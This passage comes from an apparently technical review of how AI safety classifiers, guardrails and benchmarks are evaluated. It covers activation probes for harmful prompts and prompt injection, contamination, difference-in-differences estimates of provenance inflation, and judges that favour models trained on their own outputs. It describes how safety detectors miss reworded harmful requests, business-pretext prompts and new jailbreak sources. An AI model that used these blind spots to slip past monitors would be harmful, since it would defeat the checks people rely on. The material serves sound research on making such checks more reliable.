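If source cues caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. When Fomin deleted all 14 of Llama's flagged features, the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently compensated, and Fomin does not claim that the flagged features cause the gap. The gap is therefore much better established than any account of what the probes learned.

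Fomin also tried seven standard corrections, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed the overall score on held-out sources.

| Correction | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
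| A milder version of the same reweighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting the 22 flagged features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The tuning was limited, so a better version of one of these corrections might do more. The second correction failed, whereas removing 16 random directions lowered the score by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry some information about harm. The average hides large gains and losses. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

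Changing the classifier may help more than applying a correction. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn for nine language models. The best single-layer probe had an AUC of 0.941 when its training data included every benchmark, and averaged 0.842 on benchmarks it had not seen. A cruder method, which measures where a prompt lies along the line between the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one in each layer, fell from 0.911 to 0.889. These drops are approximate, because the first figure in each pair pools all the benchmarks and the second averages separate scores. But the ranking reversed, so a developer who chose between the two methods on a random split would have picked the one that does worse on new benchmarks.

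### Whether single-class datasets explain everything

An obvious objection to Fomin's result is that the benchmark was set up to make classifiers fail. Eleven of its 17 datasets have only one label, so a classifier can predict the label by recognizing the dataset, and a sensible developer would mix harmful and harmless prompts within each source.

Fomin answers by looking only at the mixed datasets. One of the six, BIPIA, is 95.3 per cent malicious and so hardly counts as mixed. On the other five, the gap between cross-validation and held-out sources averaged 12.5 points, weighted by size, and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Single-class datasets therefore do not create the whole effect. They may even lower the overall gap, because probes get nearly everything right on the easiest harmless datasets under either method.

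The exact figure may be unreliable, because the gap reported with BIPIA included, 41.1 points, is impossible for the probe in the main results. That probe classified 63.1 per cent of BIPIA correctly when BIPIA was held out, so its accuracy there cannot have fallen by more than 36.9 points, and it fell by less on the other datasets. The appendix with the mixed-only analysis probably used a different version of the probe. The main results still support the same conclusion, since accuracy on the four mixed datasets with official test sets fell by an average of 14.9 points, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

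Two doubts remain. First, a mixed dataset can itself be a compilation that takes its harmful prompts from one place and its harmless ones from another, in which case the shortcut still exists inside it. A provenance record would show this, but the label counts do not. Second, leaving out a dataset removes its source cues, but it also removes the only training examples of any attack that no other dataset contains. The probes handled the same datasets well under cross-validation, so inherent difficulty does not explain the held-out gap. Part of the gap can still come from a lack of relevant training, and an evaluator should not report all of it as provenance inflation.

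### What a probe learns from two sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what such probes detect. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, as much earlier work had done. On new prompts from the same two sources, the probes were more than 98 per cent accurate for every combination of model and dataset.

They then tested probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless source on datasets not used in training. The table shows the percentage classified correctly for two of the seven models. Dolly is the harmless test set, and the other two are harmful.

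| Model | Harmful training source | Same sources | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTails | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The probes classified most of the new harmful requests as harmless. One likely reason is that AdvBench's requests are phrased as instructions, like much of Alpaca, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would misclassify them.

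This is close to the worst case, because with one source per label, the source predicts the label perfectly. Fomin's Llama probe, trained on all the other datasets, caught 90.8 per cent of AdvBench. Training on more sources helped much less on HarmBench, where the probe still missed over half.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with a basic statistical classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the original sources, so a high score there doesn't require understanding harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified these prompts as harmless only 8 to 37 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to break the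 original pattern, accuracy rose to between 82.7 and 100 per cent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts as harmful.

Together, these results are good evidence that the probes relied on instruction patterns and trigger words. The rewording test is the weakest evidence. Rewording by GPT-4o also gives the text GPT-4o's style, which the probes may have associated with harmless data. Wang and colleagues reworded only the innocent versions, so the test does not show how often a probe would miss a harmful request phrased in an unfamiliar way.

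They also asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models correctly classified at least 96.5 per cent of AdvBench and HarmBench and 99.8 per cent of the harmless sets. The requests were therefore not ambiguous, and the models could classify them even when probes reading their activations could not. However, these benchmarks are old and public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

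### Holding out by date

If a dataset records when each prompt appeared, an evaluator can train a detector on the early prompts and test it on the later ones. This comes closer to real use, where a detector receives prompts written after its training ended. It also works when the prompts come from a stream with no clear division into sources.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the next nine, over which the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. At a threshold that falsely flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, this fixed detector caught 95.8 per cent of jailbreaks, while a version retrained every week caught 99.7 per cent. The retrained version did equally well with human labels and with the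 detector's own verdicts as labels.

These losses are far smaller than those from holding out a whole dataset, partly because of how the benchmark was made. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates, sampled according to their popularity at the time, so many templates recur for months. They filled the templates with harmful requests from the same few collections throughout and took all the harmless prompts from WildChat. Splitting by date therefore changes the mix of templates but leaves every other origin in both training and test.

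The retrained detector did much worse on material from outside the benchmark. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of machine-generated jailbreak absent from their data, and it caught 9 per cent of one and 12 per cent of the other. A detector can thus keep up with gradual change within its sources and still fail on a new source. A good result on later prompts shows only that the detector can keep up with gradual change, unless the provenance record confirms that those prompts have new origins.

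### Datasets with a common ancestor

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation assumes that the held-out dataset is unrelated to the remaining ones. Many pairs of safety datasets violate this assumption, such as WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, or AdvBench and StrongREJECT. If one dataset in such a pair is held out while the other stays in training, the test is still partly a same-source test and the gap will look too small.

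Fomin merged the Gandalf and Mosscap datasets in advance because both contain attempts to extract a password from a model, and both give the model the same opening instructions. If Gandalf had been held out alone, its 114 prompts would have been used to test a probe trained on 10,000 Mosscap prompts with the same opening. An audit still found that 10.5 per cent of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. The held-out harmless datasets were therefore not entirely new to the probes, which probably made the gap look smaller than it is.

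Fomin also tried holding out whole categories of attack. Leaving out AdvBench and HarmBench together lowered accuracy on them to 44.6 per cent, from 71.1 per cent when each was left out separately. Training on one had evidently improved the probe's accuracy on the other. The experiment cannot show whether this was because the two share an origin or because the probe had other direct requests to train on. For the jailbreak and indirect-injection categories, holding out the whole category rather than each dataset separately changed accuracy by a point or less.

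Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran a similar comparison on 11 datasets, seven about safety in the narrow sense and four about legal and professional rules. Their simple probe averaged an AUC of 0.849 when calibrated on the dataset it was tested on and 0.728 when that dataset was held out. On BeaverTails, however, the probe scored 0.810 with that dataset's own data and 0.820 without it. PKU-SafeRLHF, which shares several creators with BeaverTails, had stayed in the training pool. This fits the idea that a related dataset can substitute for the missing one, but it is a single case. In Sim and Park's study, BeaverTails was among the hardest benchmarks when held out, even though PKU-SafeRLHF was in the training data there too.

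When Sadhu and colleagues held out all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets at once, the AUCs were 0.55 and 0.48, about the same as guessing. These groups reflect the type of task, so the drop is better evidence of poor transfer between tasks than of the effect of shared origins. Good scores on held-out datasets can also be misleading. In the same study, a classifier based only on word counts averaged 0.728 on held-out datasets, exactly the same as the probe. Splitting data by source does not remove vocabulary that many of the sources share.

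The folds, meaning the groups of data left out together, should therefore follow the provenance record, not the dataset names. Suppose datasets A and B draw on one prompt pool, B and C come from one generator, and D is unrelated. The evaluator leaves out A and B together to test for dependence on the prompt pool, and B and C together to test for dependence on the generator. To rule out both at once, they leave out all three and train on D alone. Linking datasets by every possible origin soon puts everything in one fold, so it usually makes sense to test one kind of origin at a time.

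Checking these groupings with a source classifier takes little effort. Suh and Chang trained one to tell apart each of the 21 pairs among their seven collections. They also trained models to imitate the users in each collection and measured how much worse each model predicted the users of the other collections. The easier a pair was to tell apart, the more the predictions worsened, with a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86 depending on the base model. The hardest pair to tell apart was two releases of WildChat, where the classifier's accuracy was 62.8 per cent, against 50 for guessing. Accuracy that low is a good reason to keep two datasets in the same fold.

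High classifier accuracy in telling two datasets apart does not show that they are independent. If someone wraps HarmBench's requests in a new template, a classifier will easily tell the result from the original, although every request is the same. You can find that shared origin only in the record of where the requests came from.

The other limit is that an evaluator has to train *K* models for *K* folds. This takes minutes per fold for a linear probe, but may be too expensive for the alignment training of a large chat model. In that case, the evaluator can run just the fold that looks most suspicious from the record. If one generator wrote prompts for every available dataset, no choice of folds can hold it out, so the test prompts have to come from a new source.

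## Estimating how much of a gain comes from the shared origin

When a model scores differently on a public benchmark and on an evaluator's new prompts, contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the new prompts may be harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions and on reworded versions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even clean base models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording, because rewording had made the questions harder for every model. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test had about the same gap.

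### Two large gaps in safety tests

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2 to 49.7 per cent. Young interprets the drop on new prompts as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks, and perhaps of contamination, but says the study cannot prove contamination.

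The new prompts differed in kind from the public ones. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, whereas in one of the new prompts, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. That request would be harder for any guardrail to recognise as harmful, and some people would let it through. On average, the models were wrong on 96.8 per cent of the 28 prompts with a business pretext, and the best model caught only a quarter. No model in Young's comparison scored above 51 per cent on the new set.

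The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also changed. The public set had 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, so a guardrail that rarely raises an alarm would do much better on the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell by 26 points overall, but Young's figures imply that it fell by only 3 points on harmful prompts, catching about 22 per cent of the public ones and 19 per cent of the new ones. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a drop of 53 to 62 points, depending on how it handled the ten harmless prompts. The sampling error on the new set is about 8 points, so chance doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The study can't separate the effect of harder prompts from the effect of what Qwen3Guard learned about the public sources.

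Granite's small loss is also weak evidence that it is a good model, because the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in the public set. Many of its misses may have been responses that Young's software could not read as a verdict, since Young reports that the model let through only 12.5 per cent of harmful prompts.

Wedd (2026), in *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, used a comparison model to separate the effect of contamination from that of harder prompts. Qwen3-8B, a chat model, complied with 9 of 59 AdvBench requests and 59 of 60 new ones, a gap of 83 percentage points. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-nano-30b complied with 13 of 30 and 46 of 60, a gap of 33 points. Wedd takes Nemotron's gap as the effect of harder prompts and attributes the remaining 50 points of Qwen's gap to contamination.

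This subtraction assumes that both models faced the same increase in difficulty from the new prompts. These were scenarios about robots and other machines, longer than AdvBench's one-line requests, and they often hid the harm in a series of innocent-looking steps or in technical vocabulary. Qwen3-8B may be worse than Nemotron at spotting physical danger. Nemotron may also have trained on data derived from AdvBench, in which case the 50 points would be too low. Sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about 27 to 73 points, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because many AdvBench requests repeat each other.

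The grading is also weak. Wedd's software searched the responses for refusal phrases, and its agreement with a language-model grader was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.10 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wedd argues that the errors cancel because the same software graded both sets of prompts, but this is true only if the errors are equally common in both. A model asked for malware usually gives a stock apology, whereas a model controlling a crane might decline by proposing a safer plan, which the software could miss. A larger Qwen model returned nothing for 11 of 28 new prompts, and the software counted those blanks as compliance. For a third model, Trinity Large Preview, the paper gives the compliance rate on new prompts as both 88.1 and 56.7 per cent, so the gap between the two sets could be 51 points or 20.

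### Subtracting one gain from the other

A better comparison uses the same model before the training in question. Its earlier scores show how hard each test was for it to begin with. Suppose a developer trains a model on data from one generator and measures how often it refuses harmful requests:

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 60% | 95% | 35 |
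| Independent-source | 40% | 55% | 15 |

The final scores are 40 points apart, but 20 of those points were there before the training began. Write *S₀* and *S₁* for the same-source scores before and after training, and *I₀* and *I₁* for the independent-source scores. Suppose the training makes the model safer by an amount worth *g* points on either test, and the shared origin adds another *π* points on the same-source test only. Then

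*S₁ − S₀ = g + π* and *I₁ − I₀ = g*,

and subtracting one from the other gives the provenance inflation:

*π = (S₁ − S₀) − (I₁ − I₀) = 35 − 15 = 20 points*.

Each test's difficulty cancels out because it affects the scores before and after training equally. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If each test has 200 prompts, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 8 to 32 points, so measuring even a large inflation well requires a fairly large test.

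Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the same method to measure how much a language model memorises. They compared how much more predictable a batch of text became after the model trained on it with the change for text the model never trained on. Their estimate depends on two assumptions, both of which carry over to safety scores:

- **Parallel trends.** Without the shared origin, the training would have raised both scores by the same amount.
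- **No anticipation.** The shared origin had no effect on the scores before training. If the starting model had already trained on data from the same source, *S₀* is inflated too, and the subtraction hides that part of the inflation.

Evaluators can't test the parallel-trends assumption directly, because they can't observe the same training without the shared origin. But they can run the calculation on two independent-source tests, treating one as if it were the same-source test. The result should be close to zero. If it is 15 points, an estimate of 20 points for the real pair is weak evidence that the shared origin contributed to the gain.

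The independent test also determines which kinds of inflation the estimate can include. Xiao and Cheng applied a similar subtraction to Llama 2 models from Dekoninck and colleagues' contamination experiments, using reworded questions as the second test. After they subtracted the clean base model's gap between original and reworded questions, models trained on the test questions still scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original wording. Two models trained only on a benchmark's official training set showed no such advantage (−1.2 points).

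The method therefore distinguishes memorised questions from ordinary training. But an official training set usually shares its origin with the test set, so those two models were probably trained on data with the same origin as the test but none of its questions. Any benefit from the common origin would have raised the scores on both wordings and cancelled out, so the near-zero result can't be used to judge provenance inflation. Likewise, if one judge grades both tests and favours the trained model on both, that advantage cancels. The estimate includes only the effects of origins that the same-source test has and the independent-source test lacks.

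### When a score is close to its limit

A test that starts at 60 per cent can rise by 40 points at most, and one that starts at 90 per cent can rise by only 10. Equal gains in points are therefore a strange thing to expect from tests with very different starting scores. The usual alternative is to measure change in log-odds, *ln(p / (1 − p))*, which have no upper limit. In the worked example,

*[ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.60/0.40)] − [ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.40/0.60)] ≈ 2.54 − 0.61 = 1.93*.

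To convert this back into points, we can apply the increase from the independent-source test, where the odds of a refusal rose by a factor of 1.83, to the same-source test. The odds there would have risen from 1.5 to 2.75, which is a refusal rate of 73 per cent. The actual rate was 95 per cent, so the inflation is about 22 points by this method, compared with the earlier estimate of 20.

The two scales will not always agree so well. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another, and advises researchers to justify the scale they use. For yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals, the usual choice is between assuming equal changes in probability and assuming equal changes in log-odds (*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, 2024). An evaluator can avoid much of the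 problem by choosing an independent test on which the starting model scores about the same as on the same-source test. If the two starting scores are equal, both scales agree on whether there was any inflation.

### An estimate from published results

Few safety papers test models both on prompts that share a source with the training data and on prompts that don't, and report the scores before and after training. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025), which describes a way to make synthetic preference data, does. Its training prompts and 217 of its test prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The table shows the percentage of responses that the StrongREJECT grader marked as harmful, so a larger drop means a larger gain in safety.

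| Model | Test | Before | After | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | HH-RLHF (same source) | 10.14 | 0.46 | 9.68 |
| | JailbreakBench | 52.00 | 15.00 | 37.00 |
| | HarmBench | 34.38 | 7.19 | 27.19 |
| | AdvBench | 54.04 | 7.88 | 46.16 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | HH-RLHF (same source) | 16.59 | 11.06 | 5.53 |
| | JailbreakBench | 44.00 | 22.00 | 22.00 |
| | HarmBench | 33.12 | 16.56 | 16.56 |
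| | AdvBench | 47.69 | 17.88 | 29.81 |

For Alpaca, the harmful rate fell by 9.7 points on the same-source test and by an average of 36.8 points on the other three, so the estimated gain from the shared origin is −27 points. For Mistral, the estimate is −17 points. Measured in points, both models improved less on the same-source test than on the others.

But Alpaca's same-source rate started at 10 per cent, so it could not have fallen by 37 points. In log-odds, Alpaca's estimate becomes positive, at about +1.1, while Mistral's stays negative, at about −0.65. Alpaca's positive estimate depends on a single harmful response out of 217 after training, and with three it would have been about zero. Its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 3.2, so it is compatible with no inflation or a great deal.

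The data also fail the check on parallel trends. Treating AdvBench as the same-source test and HarmBench as the independent one gives an "inflation" of 19 points for Alpaca and 13 for Mistral, although the training prompts came from neither benchmark. The same training evidently changes scores on the two benchmarks by very different amounts.

The Alpaca model also violates the no-anticipation assumption, because it had already been fine-tuned on HH-RLHF before this training. That earlier round may be one reason its harmful rate on those prompts was so low. The estimate can include only what the second round added.

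The results show no sign of provenance inflation for Mistral and are inconclusive for Alpaca. They do show that both models became much safer on benchmarks from other sources, which is more useful to know for most purposes. To estimate the inflation itself, Chae and colleagues would have needed HH-RLHF prompts hard enough that the starting models failed on them about as often as on the other benchmarks.

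### Training on two sources and testing on both

An evaluator who can train models has a way around the difference between tests. In a crossed design, each benchmark serves as the same-source test for one model and as the independent-source test for another. Two generators, A and B, each write a training set and a benchmark from the same instructions. The evaluator trains one copy of a model on A's data and another copy on B's, and tests both copies on both benchmarks. Suppose these are the percentages of responses that are safe:

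| Training data | Benchmark from A | Benchmark from B |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 94 | 80 |
| From B | 82 | 90 |

Suppose each score is the sum of a common level *m*, the quality *q* of the training data, the easiness *e* of the benchmark and, when both come from the same generator, the inflation *π*. With the training source written first, the four scores are

*AA = m + q_A + e_A + π*

*AB = m + q_A + e_B*

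*BA = m + q_B + e_A*

*BB = m + q_B + e_B + π*.

Adding the two matched scores and subtracting the two unmatched ones leaves only the inflation, counted twice:

*π = (AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2 = (94 + 90 − 80 − 82) / 2 = 11 points*.

Better training data from A would raise a model's scores on both benchmarks, and an easier benchmark from A would raise both models' scores, so both effects would cancel. In this example, A's data raise scores by 1 point more than B's and A's benchmark is 3 points easier, but neither difference affects the 11 points. The evaluator doesn't need the starting model's scores.

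Differences in subject matter between the generators do not cancel out. If generator A writes mostly about fraud and generator B mostly about weapons, the model trained on A's data will do better on A's benchmark because it has learned about fraud, which is real but narrow knowledge. The evaluator should therefore give both generators the same list of topics, with the same number of prompts for each. Matching topics also avoids a problem with leave-one-dataset-out tests, where the removed dataset may have held the only examples of some attack.

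The design also can't detect inflation from anything A and B have in common, such as a harm taxonomy or a judge, because it can raise all four scores. If A's inflation differs from B's, the formula gives their average, and the evaluator can't recover the separate values from the four scores. Ceiling effects still matter, so the calculation is worth repeating in log-odds, which gives 1.02 here. With 500 prompts in each benchmark, sampling error is about 3 points either way. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different models, so the evaluator should train several copies on each source.

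*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used a crossed design for individual test items. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had a gap that the model had to fill with one of four values. Only a private list showed which value was right, so a model that had not seen the list could only guess. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, with the same amount of training for both. Every task therefore had a score from a copy that had seen its answer and one from a copy that hadn't. Comparing the two scores cancelled out the task's difficulty and the general effect of extra training.

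Across two language models and two programming languages, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The gains were almost the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, when Singh reworded the tasks, which again shows that rewording a test can leave the inflation in place.

The size of these effects can't be used to estimate the gain on safety benchmarks, because the model had to memorise arbitrary facts and each training record appeared 32 times. Singh also varied which items a model had seen, rather than which source they came from. But a safety team could use the same experimental design and replace the two sets of answers with data from two generators.

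### Giving every model the same preparation

An evaluator comparing models from different developers often cannot repeat their training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes training every model on the same relevant data before testing it. If one model leads only because its developer prepared it for that kind of test, the lead should disappear once the others have had the same preparation.

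The researchers tried this on 56 base models with two benchmarks, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 maths problems before the GSM8K test. After this, the newer models' lead was small and statistically insignificant. The extra training helped the older models a great deal and the newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

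Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers fine-tuned older models on the task data, and the fine-tuned versions outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Training both versions further on the task data then removed the lead.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format, in which the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorisation is a poor explanation for the lead, and the newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice.

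Equal preparation also changed the order of the models, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording the questions barely changed the order of 47 public models (a rank correlation of 0.997). The two results are compatible because rewording can reveal memorised items, while equal preparation also removes advantages from practice. A model that has practised multiple choice keeps that advantage when the questions are reworded.

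In a larger follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training before testing them on each of 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between the model rankings on different benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means an identical order.

For a safety benchmark, an evaluator could fine-tune two chat models on the same prompts from the benchmark's source and then compare them. If one model's lead disappears, the lead may have come from familiarity with that source. But models can learn to refuse from few examples, so both might refuse 99 per cent of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning, and any lead would disappear regardless of its cause. The evaluator would have to stop training well before that point.

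A more basic objection to using this method for safety is that the extra training changes the behaviour the evaluator set out to measure. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a test of a model's potential and say that direct evaluation is still useful for assessing models as deployed. Someone choosing a base model for further safety training may care about potential, but someone deciding whether to release a chat model needs to know how it behaves now.

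The result also depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs no training set. The model is first trained on a single question with a known answer. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times and is rewarded for matching its most common answer. Before this training, maths models with extra fine-tuning led their base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, most of the lead was gone, although models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

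Rewarding the most common answer makes sense in maths, where a competent model's most common answer is often right. But a poorly trained model's most common response to harmful requests may be to comply, and rewarding that response would train it to comply more often.

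## When the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data

Comparing the gains on two tests can miss inflation that comes from the judge, because the same judge usually grades both. Suppose a developer trains a small model on GPT-4o's responses and then has GPT-4o grade it. The small model will pick up some of GPT-4o's habits, such as how it opens an answer, when it uses a list and how it words a warning. If GPT-4o gives higher marks to text with those habits, the small model's score rises on every benchmark that GPT-4o grades, even if all the prompts are new.

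Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this kind of inflation and measured it. They call a model trained on a generator's text that generator's student, and they distinguish three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

- **Same model.** One model writes the training data and grades the student.
- **Inheritance.** A developer made one of the two by fine-tuning the other, or by training on its output.
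- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes of one model line, such as GPT.

### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B respond to 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of responses. They used the students' base versions because the chat versions may already have learned from other models' output. Each of the three models that wrote the training responses then judged the students by choosing the better of two students' responses to each question. The questions were 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, which both test general chat quality.

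Let *WR(i, j)* be the win rate of generator *i*'s student when model *j* is the judge. The student's average over the two judges is

*AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2*,

and the preference leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its own generator exceeds that average:

*PLS(i, j) = ½ · [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]*.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student of GPT-4o won 55.1 per cent of its comparisons with the Mistral student of Gemini when GPT-4o was the judge, and 36.8 per cent when Gemini was the judge. Gemini's student won the other 44.9 and 63.2 per cent. Changing the judge therefore moved the win rate by 18.3 points and reversed the result. GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95 per cent across the two judges, and its 55.1 is 19.9 per cent above that average. Gemini's student averaged 54.05 per cent, and its 63.2 is 16.9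 per cent above that average. The score is the mean of these two increases, 18.4 per cent.

The calculation resembles the crossed design described earlier, with judges in place of benchmarks, so differences in quality between the students largely cancel out. But the score can't show which of the two judges is biased. It also counts any standard that a model applies both when it writes and when it judges, such as a preference for brief answers, which some users may share. For an outside comparison, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' responses to 100 of the questions. Relative to the human verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least.

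The table gives the score in per cent, averaged over both benchmarks. Li and colleagues added the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Generators that also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |
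| Llama and Claude | −3.5 | 0.9 |

Preference leakage was large in some pairs and absent in others. A score near zero may mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that the two generators write too similarly for either judge to favour one. Scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. When Li and colleagues reworded them, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7 to 38.7.

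### What makes it stronger or weaker

Li and colleagues then varied the set-up for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training responses | 23.6 |
| A student of the judge wrote them | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9 |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8 |
| The judge only chose between existing responses, for training with DPO | 5.2 |
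| The judge's responses served as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7 |

In the second row, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's text wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. GPT-4o wrote none of the new model's training responses, yet the score was almost as high as with training directly on GPT-4o's text. A provenance record that included only the immediate generator would list the Mistral model and omit GPT-4o.

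The low score for DPO is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to the training method, since learning from pairs may leave less of a trace than imitating responses. But the generators' role also changed in this experiment, where they only labelled responses that other models had written. So the result offers little reassurance to a developer who uses DPO on pairs whose preferred responses the judge wrote.

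Leakage also increased with the share of the generator's text in the training data. Li and colleagues varied this share from 10 to 70 per cent, with the rest written by humans or other models, and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

The judges favoured their own students' responses but seemed unable to recognise them. They were right 41.0 to 53.2 per cent of the time when asked whether a response came from their student, and 29.8 to 52.0 per cent of the time when asked to pick their student's response from a pair. Guessing would give 50 per cent in a balanced test. However, a small BERT classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4 per cent of the time, so the students' texts differ in recognisable ways.

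Li and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the responses to remove traces of the generator. Neutralising their style lowered the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5 to 9.0, and neutralising their format lowered it to 9.8. The same changes lowered the Llama and Gemini score only from 18.8 to about 14.5. Surface features therefore explain part of the leakage. The rest may come from features that survived the rewriting, or from differences in content that the judges value differently.

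### Preference for a judge's own outputs

Many studies measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses. A developer can avoid it by never letting a model grade itself, but this does not prevent preference leakage, in which the judge grades a different model that learned from the judge.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures self-preference on criteria that a program can check, such as the instruction to avoid commas in IFEval, one of its benchmarks. Among criteria that responses had failed, it compares how often each judge wrongly passed its own responses with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Eleven of the twelve judges wrongly passed their own responses more often, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

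On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures. This is a ratio of small numbers, because 97 per cent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. The ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups of problems that were about equally hard to judge. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points out of 100. The two Llama judges, however, overrated their own responses less than other models' responses.

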